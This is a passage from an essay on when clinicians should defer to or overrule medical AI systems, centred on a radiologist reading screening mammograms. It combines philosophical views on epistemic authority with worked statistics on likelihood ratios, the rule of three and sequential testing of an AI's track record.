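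This can happen when a model applies one cutoff to everybody. It may rank patients equally well within two groups, yet raise more false alarms in one because people without disease in that group tend to get higher scores. That difference doesn't prove that the models were recognising race. A hospital that audited only the AUC would have missed the difference, and a radiologist looking at one image could not have noticed it.

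A doctor can check the system's finding in a single patient with another test, but can take a biopsy only if there is something to sample. If the system detected a cancer before it was visible on any scan, the extra tests might find nothing and the hospital might record a false alarm, at least until the cancer appeared during follow-up. So the better the system was at detecting what nobody else can, the longer its record would take to show it.

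People may also learn to see more than they do now. *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* examines whether untrained people can learn to detect a "gist" of abnormality just by being told the right answer after each image. This gist is an impression from the breast tissue as a whole, which untrained people repeatedly fail to pick up. The paper cites an earlier study in which people with no medical training learned to recognise obviously abnormal mammograms at better than chance after about 600 practice cases. That task is much easier than finding what radiologists miss, but the result is a reason not to treat the present limits of human perception as permanent.

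### Real structure or artefact?

A hidden feature that predicts cancer could be an undiscovered sign of disease. It could also be an artefact of imaging or image processing that happens to correlate with disease. Either would produce correct answers for as long as the correlation lasted.

Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues seem to have become more cautious about this. In a 2020 preprint, they said that the detail the networks used for microcalcifications might be spurious or might represent new biomarkers (measurable signs of disease). They were sure the detail used for soft tissue lesions was spurious, because radiologists manage with other features that remain visible after blurring. In the version published in 2022, they conclude only that people and networks use different features.

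The later wording is better. Radiologists can do without the fine detail, but it may still be related to cancer, since a disease can have more than one good sign. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski et al., 2021) warns that human bias can distort how researchers interpret such comparisons, and calling a feature spurious because people don't use it looks like an example.

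The preprint suggests that the networks may have relied on the borders of lesions, while radiologists relied more on the bright areas inside. Borders are real anatomy, but this explanation doesn't fit well with the finding that much of the detail lay outside the areas radiologists had marked. A border could, however, fall outside a small marked area. If the explanation is right, the networks could still do badly in a population with denser breasts than the women they were trained on, because dense tissue often hides the borders.

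Researchers have investigated the race signal more thoroughly. Gichoya and colleagues thought differences in how hospitals take images could not explain it, because networks trained at one hospital could also detect race at others, and the signal persisted when all the images came from one place or one type of machine. They could not identify the cause.

Later work points more towards artefacts. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024) found that a network could predict race very accurately from a single MRI image of the heart, but noticeably less well from hand-drawn outlines of the heart in those images. The signal seemed to come mostly from outside the heart, and half the time the network's heat maps highlighted areas with image artefacts. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* reports that other researchers could identify race from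 only a count of the pixels in each shade of grey, which contains no anatomical structure. Whether the X-rays pass through the chest from the front or the back also contributes. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes in words how two sets of images differ, attributes race prediction largely to "non-biological confounders".

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested whether networks could predict age, sex and race from ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, which makes sense because hearts change with age and differ between the sexes. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well to other institutions. The networks seemed to base them on other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large populations.

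Testing a signal at other hospitals doesn't reliably show whether it is real or an artefact, because an artefact can carry over if the hospitals share the practice that produces it. In Gichoya's results, the race signal in chest X-rays carried over very well, but it may still come largely from how hospitals take the images.

Showing experts the cue doesn't always help either. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes a method that turns whatever a network responds to into visible changes in an image, so that a panel can inspect them. In chest X-rays, the network estimated a lower chance that the patient was Black when the collarbone was higher relative to the top of the lungs. The panel thought this might reflect the direction from which the X-ray was taken, but that explanation predicted the opposite result, so they still didn't know what the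 feature meant.

The evidence suggests that much of the race signal is an artefact, but we can't infer from this what a mammography system uses to find cancer. If it uses an artefact, the radiologist can rely on that artefact only as long as the practice that produces it stays the same.

### What never reaches the machine

The clinician also has information that the system lacks. A patient may mention a symptom that nobody wrote down, or look much sicker than her test results suggest. Wagner (2026), in *Why care resists coding*, discusses automated check-ins that ask patients about pain, fever and medication after they leave hospital. He argues that a professional can interpret an ambiguous answer and notice what the patient leaves out. His point applies even more strongly to a system that receives only an image.

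How much a clinician gains from information the machine lacks depends on the job. An emergency doctor talks to her patient and examines him. A radiologist reading screening mammograms often never meets the women, and may know little about them beyond their age and their earlier images. So an argument for human judgement that relies on this extra information may be fairly weak in screening, even though it is strong at the bedside.

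Knowing what a patient wants is different from knowing about his disease. If a frail patient says he would rather go home than have another procedure, his doctor learns something about what she should do, though nothing about his disease. She would need this information however accurate the system became.

### A test of whether doctors add anything

Doctors often believe they know things a formula leaves out. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a way to test whether this knowledge improves doctors' predictions. They tried it on 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with acute bleeding in the stomach or bowel, where doctors had to decide whom to admit.

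The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard tool, estimates a patient's risk from upper gastrointestinal bleeding using nine characteristics, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. It doesn't include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding much worse. The medical record may omit this too, but the doctor can ask the patient.

Comparing the doctors' accuracy with the score's would not settle whether such questions help. Alur and colleagues explain why with a simple model:

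Y = X + U + noise

A doctor can predict a patient's outcome less accurately than an algorithm and still have information that the algorithm lacks. The algorithm may use its information very precisely, while the doctor may sort both that information and her own only into high or low, and do even that inconsistently.

The test therefore asks whether the doctors' decisions still go with the outcomes among patients who look identical to the score. It works like this:

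1. The researchers pair patients who match on all nine characteristics. As far as the score is concerned, the two are the same patient.
2. They count how many mistakes the doctors made in these pairs. Admitting someone who turned out not to need it is a mistake, and so is sending home someone who did.
3. For each pair they toss a coin, in effect, and on heads they swap the two patients' decisions. Then they count the mistakes again.
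4. They repeat this 1,000 times. If the doctors know nothing useful beyond the nine characteristics, their real decisions should do no better than the swapped ones.

A swap changes the number of mistakes only if the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two turned out to need admission. Of 1,000 perfectly matched pairs, 44 were like this, and in 42 of them the doctors had admitted the right patient. If the doctors had known no more than the score, this would be like getting 42 heads in 44 coin tosses. The test gives that a probability below one in a thousand.

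Yet the doctors did not have an impressive record. The table compares their decisions with simple rules that admit everyone above a certain score.

| Who decides | Admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The last rule is by far the most accurate, but it would send home more than a quarter of the patients who needed admission. Admitting everyone above 1 is a more credible alternative to the doctors' judgment, since it misses slightly more of these patients than they do but avoids many unnecessary admissions. Alur and colleagues conclude that an algorithm can arguably be better than the doctors and still lack information that they have. So even if the mammography system has a better record than the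 radiologist, her disagreement with it may still be useful.

The 42 out of 44 is weaker evidence if the doctors' decisions partly produced the outcomes they seemed to predict. Alur and colleagues counted a patient as having needed admission if he had an urgent procedure in hospital, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted within 30 days. Only admitted patients could have the urgent procedure straight away, and being in hospital may have made a procedure more likely. Alur and colleagues reduce this worry by noting that a different specialist usually decided on the procedure, and that readmissions would catch many wrongly discharged patients. They acknowledge that their method does not account for decisions that affect outcomes.

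The test also measures only whether predictions are correct. If a doctor let a patient go home because the patient badly wanted to, and the patient came back a week later, the test would count that as a mistake. A nine-item score is also much easier to outperform than a modern AI system. A model that also received the medication list might have some of the information these doctors had.

No two mammograms are identical, so nobody could repeat the experiment on them in this form. Alur and colleagues offer a variant in which X is the algorithm's prediction instead of its inputs. A screening service could pair women to whom the AI gave the same score and swap the radiologist's readings, provided she had made them before seeing the AI's answer. If the swaps produced more mistakes, her readings would contain information that the AI's score did not. She might know something that isn't in the image,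 or she might be better at reading part of it. Because cancers are rare, the service would have to pool readings from many radiologists to get enough informative pairs. It would then know whether its radiologists add something on average, but an individual radiologist still wouldn't know whether she was adding anything on a given day.

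## When the AI disagrees, does the clinician's own judgement still count?

Philosophers disagree about what a person should do with her own reasons once she recognises that someone else is better placed to know. On the preemption view, she should believe the authority's verdict, which replaces her own reasons. On the total evidence view, she should weigh the verdict together with everything else she knows. A radiologist who has looked twice and found nothing would disregard both looks under preemption, but would count them under the total evidence view, though she would perhaps give them little weight.

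### Why mixing can make things worse

The usual case for preemption is that mixing your own opinion with that of a more reliable source risks making things worse. Lange traces this track-record argument to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. Your opinion can change the result only by leading you to depart from the better source, and most of the time that replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

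Suppose, as an invented example, that a clinician and an AI system each judge the same 1,000 patients, half of whom have a disease. The AI is right 95% of the time and the clinician 80%, for ill and healthy patients alike. Their errors are independent, meaning that the clinician is equally likely to be wrong about a patient whether the AI is right or wrong.

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong | Total |
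|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 760 | 190 | 950 |
| AI wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The clinician and the AI disagree on 230 patients, and the AI is right in 190 of those cases. If the clinician always follows the AI, she is right 950 times. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she is right about 875 times. Even if she keeps her own answer in only one disagreement out of ten, picked at random, her total drops to about 935.

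This is a good argument for a clinician who cannot tell the 40 patients from the 190. If she could pick out some of the 40, she would get more than 950 patients right by overruling the AI for those patients and following it for the rest. The emergency doctors who were less accurate than a simple bleeding score may have been able to do the same, because they knew things the score left out.

### A duty to follow the better source

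Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that an AI system's track record can give clinicians a duty to defer to it. A general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should adopt a specialist's opinion, because the specialist knows more and makes better predictions. If an AI system outperforms the specialist in all the ways that the specialist outperforms the general practitioner, the specialist should adopt the system's opinion for the same reason.

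The duty to defer holds only if other things are equal. Bjerring and Busch mention two considerations that might excuse a clinician: practical know-how that nobody can write into a system, and a patient's right to refuse AI-assisted care.

Bjerring and Busch also assume that future AI will be more accurate than any practitioner and will have more of the relevant medical information. The second assumption matters a great deal. They cite a system for eye disease that made errors in 5.5% of its referral recommendations, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists. But they acknowledge that such differences shrank considerably when clinicians could also use the patient's history and notes, as they normally would. They set this aside because they expect future systems to have that information too, which doesn't help a clinician whose hospital's system uses only the scan.

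They then argue that honouring the duty would conflict with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and decide together. They imagine a network that estimates the risk of an aggressive breast cancer far more accurately than any doctor, and a patient, Mary, whose risk it puts at 92%. Mary asks why her risk is so high. Her doctor can't tell her, because the network combined hundreds of variables in a way nobody can follow. In a second version, the network ranks the removal of both breasts far above the hormone treatment Mary would prefer, and again her doctor can't tell her why.

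Bjerring and Busch accept that Mary and her doctor can still discuss what matters to her and choose a different treatment. They object that she can't make an informed choice without understanding the reasons for the ranking. If nobody knew how a drug worked, the doctor could at least describe the people in the trials. But the network might have relied on a mixture of education, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy that would make no sense to either of them.

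The conflict seems real, but it would arise even without preemption. If Mary's doctor weighed the network's estimate against his own reasons, he would still have to tell her that most of her estimated risk came from something he couldn't explain. He could avoid this only by ignoring the network, which would mean knowingly giving her a worse estimate. Bjerring and Busch themselves describe a version of this dilemma, in which a doctor considers recommending the less well-supported option because the patient is more likely to trust it.

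Some clinicians may feel this duty to defer without knowing the philosophical arguments for it. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about detecting melanoma, observes that once clinicians think of AI as an "expert guide", they will find it hard to justify ignoring its advice. McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022), in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, warn that clinicians who feel obliged to align with an AI system may harm their patients' treatment and rights.

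In *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Grote and Berens (2020) are more hesitant than Bjerring and Busch. They consider a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify the same patch of skin differently, with about equal confidence. Without knowing more about how the algorithm reached its answer, the dermatologist can hardly tell how much weight to give it. Grote and Berens still think "deferring would seem like a reasonable choice", because developers have probably trained and tested the algorithm on the opinions of several experts.

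An algorithm's having learned from many experts is a weaker reason to defer to it than a track record checked against biopsies. Learning from many experts can average out one dermatologist's errors, but the algorithm will also learn any mistake the experts share.

### Lange's four conditions

Lange thinks preemption is attractive but mistaken, and that the standard objections to it are stronger for AI than for human experts. One objection is that an authority may not have considered everything the user knows. Because an AI system's results are so good, users may wrongly assume it has already taken their reasons into account. Another is that people can become stuck with a bad authority. Human experts sometimes reveal that they are unreliable by hesitating or contradicting themselves, but an AI system shows few such signs. Lange also objects that a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour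 of an unexplained verdict no longer has any reasons for her conclusion.

Only the first of these objections directly challenges the claim that following the AI gives the largest number of correct answers. The worry about bad authorities is serious, but a screening service can check the AI's answers against later biopsies without waiting for it to express uncertainty. On the last objection, a defender of preemption could agree that the doctor understands less but reply that her patients are better off.

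Lange proposes that clinicians treat the AI's output as one reason among others. In practice, this means that they defer to a system with a well-established advantage unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
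- The clinician has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This view probably doesn't favour the radiologist. The system is reading the kind of image it has read for years, and nobody has found a pattern of errors. She disagrees with it, but by assumption she is less reliable. Her two looks at the mammogram may not count as new evidence, since the system had the same image. So on Lange's account, she should recall the woman unless a colleague agrees with her or she knows something that isn't in the image.

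A defender of preemption could accept the first two conditions, because they concern whether the system is an authority on this question. The two views differ over the last condition, but Lange doesn't say how good the clinician's reasons have to be. Suppose the radiologist knows that the woman once had surgery on that breast, and that scars can look like tumours. This might justify overruling the system, or the system's very good record might outweigh it.

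She may also find it hard to tell whether the system's output already reflects her reason. If it does, and she counts the reason again, she will give it too much weight. For *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2024) interviewed 13 English obstetricians and midwives about a planned system for monitoring babies' heartbeats during labour. Many wanted it to combine the heart tracing with the mother's other risk factors in a single score. Such a system would leave the clinician with fewer reasons of her own to add, and make it harder for her to know which ones they were.

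### How strong must her evidence be?

One way to answer this is with the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. In the invented example, the AI answers "disease" for 95% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones, so that answer has a likelihood ratio of 95/5, or 19. The clinician's is 80/20, or 4.

Because half the patients are ill, the odds start out even. If the AI says "disease" and the clinician says "healthy", the odds of disease are therefore 19 to 4:

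P(AI is right) = 19 / (19 + 4) ≈ 83%

This matches the table, where the AI was right in 190 of 230 disagreements. If a second clinician, just as good as the first, independently agrees with her, their likelihood ratios multiply to 16, and the chance that the AI is right falls to 19/35, or about 54%. If a third such clinician also agreed, the ratio would be 64, and the AI would probably be wrong.

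In an ordinary disagreement between one clinician and the AI, she should accept the AI's answer under both the preemption view and the total evidence view, but the two differ on how confident she should be. Under preemption she adopts the AI's verdict with 95% confidence, while under the total evidence view her own contrary judgement lowers this to 83%. That difference could change what she does, since a doctor might start a risky treatment at 95% but order another test first at 83%.

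To overrule the AI, she needs evidence about this patient that is stronger than 19 to 1, which means being right more than 95% of the time in cases like this one. Her average of 80% doesn't rule that out, because she may be much better with some patients than with others. Suppose she has an important fact the AI lacks for 100 of the 1,000 patients, and is right about 98% of them. Her evidence for these patients is 49 to 1. If she is right about 78% of the other 900, her average is still 80%.

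If she overrules the AI whenever she disagrees with it on those 100 patients, and follows it on everyone else, she will be right about 953 times in 1,000, compared with 950 if she always follows it. She will also disagree with the AI on about 223 of the other 900 patients, and it will be right on about 188 of those. If she mistakes just five of these 223 patients for her special cases, she will lose more than the three correct decisions she gained.

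The total evidence view is correct, but a clinician who tries to apply it can easily do worse than one who simply defers. That risk is lower when the AI's lead is smaller. If the AI were right only 85% of the time, her knowledge of the same 100 patients would give her 13 extra right answers, so she could make a few mistakes about when to use it and still do better than by deferring.

The figure of 19 is an average across patients. If the AI also reports how confident it is, and its probabilities are well calibrated, the clinician should use the figure for this patient. If the AI starts from even odds and gives a 60% chance of disease, its evidence is worth only 1.5 to 1. The clinician's ordinary judgement is worth 4 to 1, so hers should prevail. The same reasoning applies to Grote and Berens's dermatologist. If she and the algorithm are equally confident and equally well calibrated, neither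 is more likely to be right, so she has no reason to defer.

Few people screened for breast cancer have it, so cancer can still be unlikely after an AI flags a scan, even if the flag is strong evidence. The decision then depends on whether the chance of cancer is high enough to justify more tests.

### When both make the same mistakes

The second clinician's agreement was strong evidence because her errors were independent of the first clinician's. But two radiologists who trained in similar places and look at the same image will often make the same mistake. The table shows how the chance that the AI is right changes if, for some share of patients, the second clinician's answer is in effect a copy of the first's.

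| Share of copied answers | Combined likelihood ratio of the two clinicians | Chance that the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 54% |
| Half | 6 | 76% |
| All | 4 | 83% |

The clinician's objections are less valuable if she and the AI tend to be wrong about the same patients, because she then catches fewer of its mistakes. In the original table, both were wrong about 10 patients. If they found the same patients difficult, they might both be wrong about 30, without any change in either's overall accuracy. They would then disagree about 190 patients, and the AI would be right about 170 of them, or 89%.

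Overlap in errors also makes agreement between the clinician and the AI less reassuring. About 1.3% of the answers they agree on are wrong if their errors are independent, but 3.7% are wrong with the overlap. An AI that learned from doctors' labels is especially likely to share doctors' errors. The overlap may be smaller where the two rely on different features, as radiologists and networks did for soft tissue lesions in the blurring experiment.

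Clinicians could also combine the two opinions badly. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model" of collaboration and suggests adding the clinician's probabilities to the algorithm's and rescaling the result, which for two sources amounts to averaging. If the AI says 95% and the clinician says 20%, the average is 57.5%, although the correct figure in the invented example is 83%. If the AI says 95% and the clinician agrees at 80%, the average is 87.5%. Her agreement has lowered the probability, when independent agreement should raise it to almost 99%. Raz and Zagzebski's argument works well against averaging, but not against multiplying likelihood ratios, which already gives the better source more weight.

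### Asking another doctor

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, would send disagreements between a clinician and an AI to another human. They start from how doctors use second opinions. A patient may ask for one, a doctor may consult a colleague, or the rules may require one, as in German breast screening, where a second expert automatically checks the first expert's assessment. The two doctors are peers in each case, so neither can dismiss the other's view without justification, and they settle the disagreement by exchanging reasons.

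Kempt and Nagel argue that an AI system, however accurate, cannot be a peer in this sense because nobody can challenge its reasons. The doctor in charge has to either accept a recommendation without being able to confirm it or reject it without being able to say what is wrong with it. They worry that this leaves responsibility unclear. Their "rule of disagreement" lets AI provide the second opinion. If that opinion agrees with the doctor's diagnosis, nothing more is needed, but if it differs too much, she must consult another doctor.

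In the invented example, the rule would send 230 of the 1,000 patients to a second doctor. Suppose this doctor is as good as the first and judges each patient without knowing the earlier answers, and the hospital follows the majority of the three opinions. About 944 of the final answers would be right, compared with 950 if the hospital always followed the AI. Many hospitals would probably accept six fewer right answers to have a human who can give reasons for every disputed decision.

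But if the second doctor in effect copies the first doctor's answers for half the patients, the total falls to 872. A hospital that adopted the rule would therefore have good reason to hide the first doctor's answer until the second had written down her own. Kempt and Nagel expect the doctors to talk rather than vote. A good conversation could improve on these figures, but the results could also be worse if the second doctor is reluctant to contradict a colleague.

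The rule does not help patients when the doctor and the AI are both wrong. There are 10 such patients in the original example, and 30 if the doctor's and the AI's errors overlap. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, object that the rule treats agreement as needing no scrutiny. They cite Rosenbacke and colleagues, who call these cases "false confirmation" because the AI makes the doctor more certain of her mistake.

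### The patient with a small clot

Pozzi and colleagues reject deference, overruling and second opinions as general solutions. Their example is a 75-year-old who comes to an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has had bleeding in the stomach or bowel. A scan shows a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, but the clot is small and in a small artery.

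A hypothetical AI system, in routine use for over five years, recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a patient with a small pulmonary embolism. The doctor, Parker, prefers close monitoring without drugs, partly because the patient is stable and worried after bad experiences with blood thinners. Untreated pulmonary embolism can kill as many as 30% of patients, but small clots like this one may not always need treatment, and blood thinners can cause serious bleeding. The guidelines give no definite answer.

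Pozzi and colleagues argue against deference. They say that researchers often exaggerate how well AI performs, and that accuracy is only one of the things that matter in choosing a treatment. Parker has talked to the patient and seen how ill the patient looks. Pozzi and colleagues also object to Bjerring and Busch's remark that know-how may "excuse" a doctor who departs from the AI, because it treats the doctor's experience as second-rate from the start.

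Pozzi and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act and the World Health Organization's guidance on AI both expect humans to be able to override these systems, but neither tells a clinician when she should. A doctor who overruled the AI every time would get no benefit from it. To show the danger of overruling a system wrongly, Pozzi and colleagues cite the 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, in which five people were seriously injured after someone overruled a computerised safety system on the Smiler. They had to use an example from outside medicine because few researchers have looked for patients harmed when a doctor wrongly overruled an AI.

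A second opinion would take time, which a patient with a pulmonary embolism may not have. The second doctor might also propose a third treatment. Neither objection is very strong for a screening mammogram. Nobody has to decide within the hour, the only choice is whether to recall the woman, and English screening services already have third readers.

Pozzi and colleagues would rather treat the disagreement as useful information. It could prompt Parker to reconsider, look for more evidence or repeat a test. She might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which would partly follow the AI's advice. They oppose any standard procedure for handling disagreements, because these can arise from different evidence, different ways of weighing the same evidence or different values.

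The example is less damaging to deference than it looks. Pozzi and colleagues stipulate that the system performs about as well as human doctors, but Bjerring and Busch's duty applies only to a system that performs better. At one point Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the system compared the patient with others who were stable and generally healthy. This patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding, so Lange's conditions would give Parker grounds to set the advice aside. The compromise of a short course isn't obviously safe, because it might be too little if the clot is dangerous and still risks bleeding if the clot is harmless.

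They are right that a treatment decision includes questions that a likelihood ratio can't answer. If the patient would rather risk a clot than another bleed, Parker is weighing a preference, not making a prediction that could be less accurate than the AI's. The radiologist's disagreement is mostly about whether the woman has cancer, which is a question of fact, so accuracy counts for more.

For the radiologist, looking for more evidence would mean recalling the woman, which is what the AI recommended. The same advice would lead to a recall if the radiologist had been worried and the AI had not flagged the mammogram. If the service follows this advice consistently, either of them can trigger a recall, so it will find more cancers and raise more false alarms. That may be a sensible policy, but it is the kind of standard procedure that Pozzi and colleagues want to avoid, even though someone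 who reads 5,000 mammograms a year needs one.

### A tool or an authority?

Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, argue that the radiologist shouldn't think of the system as an authority at all. They follow the philosopher Dylan Popowicz, who holds that authority lies in the methods of medicine rather than in individual doctors. A doctor has authority because she knows how to use those methods. She uses that authority to help patients see what counts as a good reason, so they need not simply replace their beliefs with hers.

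Kerasidou and Kerasidou argue that medicine looks for causes, while machine learning finds correlations in large amounts of data. London objects that doctors also use treatments such as lithium without understanding how they work. Kerasidou and Kerasidou answer that medicine treats such gaps as problems to work on, for instance through randomised trials, and that accepting something merely because it works is a practical decision that gives no reason to think it true. They conclude that, until medicine changes its aims, AI remains a useful tool like the stethoscope or the MRI scanner.

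Randomised trials are an awkward example for this argument, because a trial can show that a drug helps patients without showing why. Researchers can test an AI system in the same way, as they did with Swedish breast screening. If authority comes from the methods of medicine, a system that has passed such a trial has some claim to it. Correlations can also be good evidence for a diagnosis. The radiologist wants to know whether this woman has cancer, and a sign that reliably goes with cancer helps to answer that even if nobody knows why the two go together.

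Many clinicians would nevertheless agree with the conclusion. The obstetricians and midwives whom Dlugatch and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as the authorities and wanted to judge a system's reliability on their own terms, though they hadn't used the system they were discussing. According to *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, most authors in this field also expect doctors to keep their authority, although it remains unclear how much weight an algorithm's disagreement should carry.

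Calling the AI a tool doesn't settle how much weight a clinician should give its answer. A biopsy is a tool too, and a radiologist who thought a lump looked harmless would change her mind if the biopsy found cancer, because biopsies are much more reliable than her impression. She would want similar evidence of the AI's reliability before giving its answer comparable weight.

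## How many correct answers are enough?

The strength of the radiologist's evidence depends on how many chances the AI has had to make the mistake she is worried about, not on how many years it has been in use. A system that reads ten images a day and one that reads ten thousand can both have been in use for five years. Her mammograms include about 25 cancers a year, so her AI has only about 25 chances a year to miss one.

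### What a perfect record leaves open

Suppose that, instead of having the 80% sensitivity assumed so far, the AI has detected all 125 cancers over five years. A system that misses one cancer in 100 on average would still have a 28% chance of detecting all 125, and one that misses one in 50 would have an 8% chance.

If a system makes errors at a rate p, and each case is independent of the others, the chance that it gets n cases in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

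(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), and recommended it for more than 30 cases. Some surgeons were then reporting no deaths or no complications after endoscopic operations.

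| Cases without an error | Upper limit on the error rate | Years, at 25 cancers a year |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 2.4% | 5 |
| 300 | 1% | 12 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 120 |

After five years without a miss, the AI could still be missing up to about one cancer in 42. A single miss among the 125 cancers would raise that limit to about one in 27. To show that the AI misses fewer than one in 1,000, the radiologist would need about 3,000 cancers without a miss, more than she will see in her career.

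A more realistic AI would have found about 100 of the 125. Its true sensitivity could then be anywhere from about 72% to 86%, a range that includes the 73.8% that Swedish radiologists achieved without AI. Narrowing the range to three points either way would take about 680 cancers, or 27 years. She would learn about false alarms much faster, because in five years she would see almost 25,000 healthy women, enough to measure specificity to within about 0.2 points.

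Kalra and Paddock found the same difficulty with self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). On American roads, about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a similar death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

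Medical AI has an advantage over those hundred cars, since one system can read mammograms for a whole country. If it reads those of 600,000 women a year, they will include about 3,000 cancers. The radiologist should therefore ask for the combined record of every clinic that uses the system, and give little weight to its record in her own clinic. The combined record helps only if the clinics use the same version on similar patients.

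### Checking after every case

The 5% in the rule of three applies only if somebody chose the number of cases in advance. A hospital that checks the record every month and approves the system as soon as the figures are good enough will approve bad systems more than 5% of the time. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that allows people to check the record after every case.

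Suppose a hospital would keep a system that misses 2% of cases of some disease, but not one that misses 5%. It accepts a 5% risk of rejecting the good system and a 5% risk of keeping the bad one. The test uses likelihood ratios:

1. Start at 1.
2. After each correct answer, multiply by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, because a correct answer is slightly more likely from the good system.
3. After each error, multiply by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4.
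4. Keep the system if the total reaches 19, which is 0.95/0.05. Reject it if the total falls to 1/19. Otherwise, wait for the next case.

Reaching 19 takes 95 correct answers in a row, and each error takes about 30 more correct answers to offset. A bad system can fail much sooner, since four errors in the first 27 cases would be enough.

If the system's true miss rate is 2%, the test takes about 220 cases on average, whereas a test with a fixed number of cases and the same risks would need about 385. But these are cases of disease, so at 25 a year the radiologist would still wait almost nine years. She would wait about as long to find out whether her AI's sensitivity was 80.5% or 73.8%, the two figures from the Swedish trial.

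The test also compares only the two rates the hospital chose. A system that misses 3.3% is about as likely to pass as to fail, so a pass doesn't show that the error rate is 2%.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2003) applied Wald's test to doctors in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*. They reexamined the records of children's heart surgery in Bristol, where too many patients had died, and of Harold Shipman, an English general practitioner who murdered many of his patients. They adjusted for each patient's risk of dying so that surgeons wouldn't look worse for taking on harder cases. Their results suggested that such monitoring could have raised the alarm much earlier.

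An AI's record also needs to be adjusted for the difficulty of its cases, since a clinic could quickly collect 95 correct answers by giving the system only obvious ones. Monitoring many doctors or systems at once requires stricter limits for raising an alarm. If each doctor had a 5% risk of a false alarm, a health service that monitored 1,000 good doctors would wrongly suspect about 50.

### Where you start makes a difference

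When the total reaches 19, the record is 19 times more likely if the system is good than if it is bad. The chance that the system is good also depends on what share of systems on the market are good. If half are good, the odds start out even, and 95 correct answers in a row raise the chance to about 95%. If only one in ten is good, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the same 95 answers raise the chance to only about 68%.

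This is Bayesian reasoning, which combines the record with a prior, meaning what someone had reason to believe beforehand. There is a convenient way to do this for error rates. The clinician treats her prior as a number of earlier cases, some of them errors, and adds the new cases to them:

Expected error rate = (earlier errors + new errors) / (earlier cases + new cases)

If similar systems missed 5 of 100 cancers elsewhere, and this one has found all 125, she should expect it to miss about 2.2% of cancers (5/225). The table shows how the expected miss rate after the same five perfect years varies with the starting assumption.

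| Prior | Expected miss rate after 125 cancers, none missed | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 miss in 2 cancers (all rates equally likely) | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Half a miss in 1 cancer | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| 5 misses in 100 cancers | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| 1 miss in 200 cancers | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Statisticians often use the first two priors when they want to assume as little as possible, but the first gives an expected miss rate twice as high as the second. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* uses this kind of conflict to argue for priors that contain real information. It also advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative", and warns that deliberately cautious estimates can backfire when people use them to make decisions.

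*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes a similar objection to using the rule of three to compare options. Suppose an AI has missed none of 30 cancers and a radiologist has missed 8 of 100. The rule gives an upper limit of 10% for the AI's miss rate, so comparing that with the radiologist's 8% would favour the radiologist, even though the AI has the better record so far. The comparison is misleading because the 10% is a worst case and the 8% is a best estimate.

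Evidence from outside the record can also inform the prior. If researchers have tested how robust the system is, or specialists have examined how its makers built it, a clinician has reason to start from a lower estimate of its error rate and can settle for fewer cases. This partly answers a question Durán and Jongsma left open about how to weigh one kind of evidence against another. The answer is only partial because someone still has to decide how many earlier cases a robustness test is worth, and sensible people could disagree about that, though they would disagree less as real cases came in.

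### The disagreements that decide it

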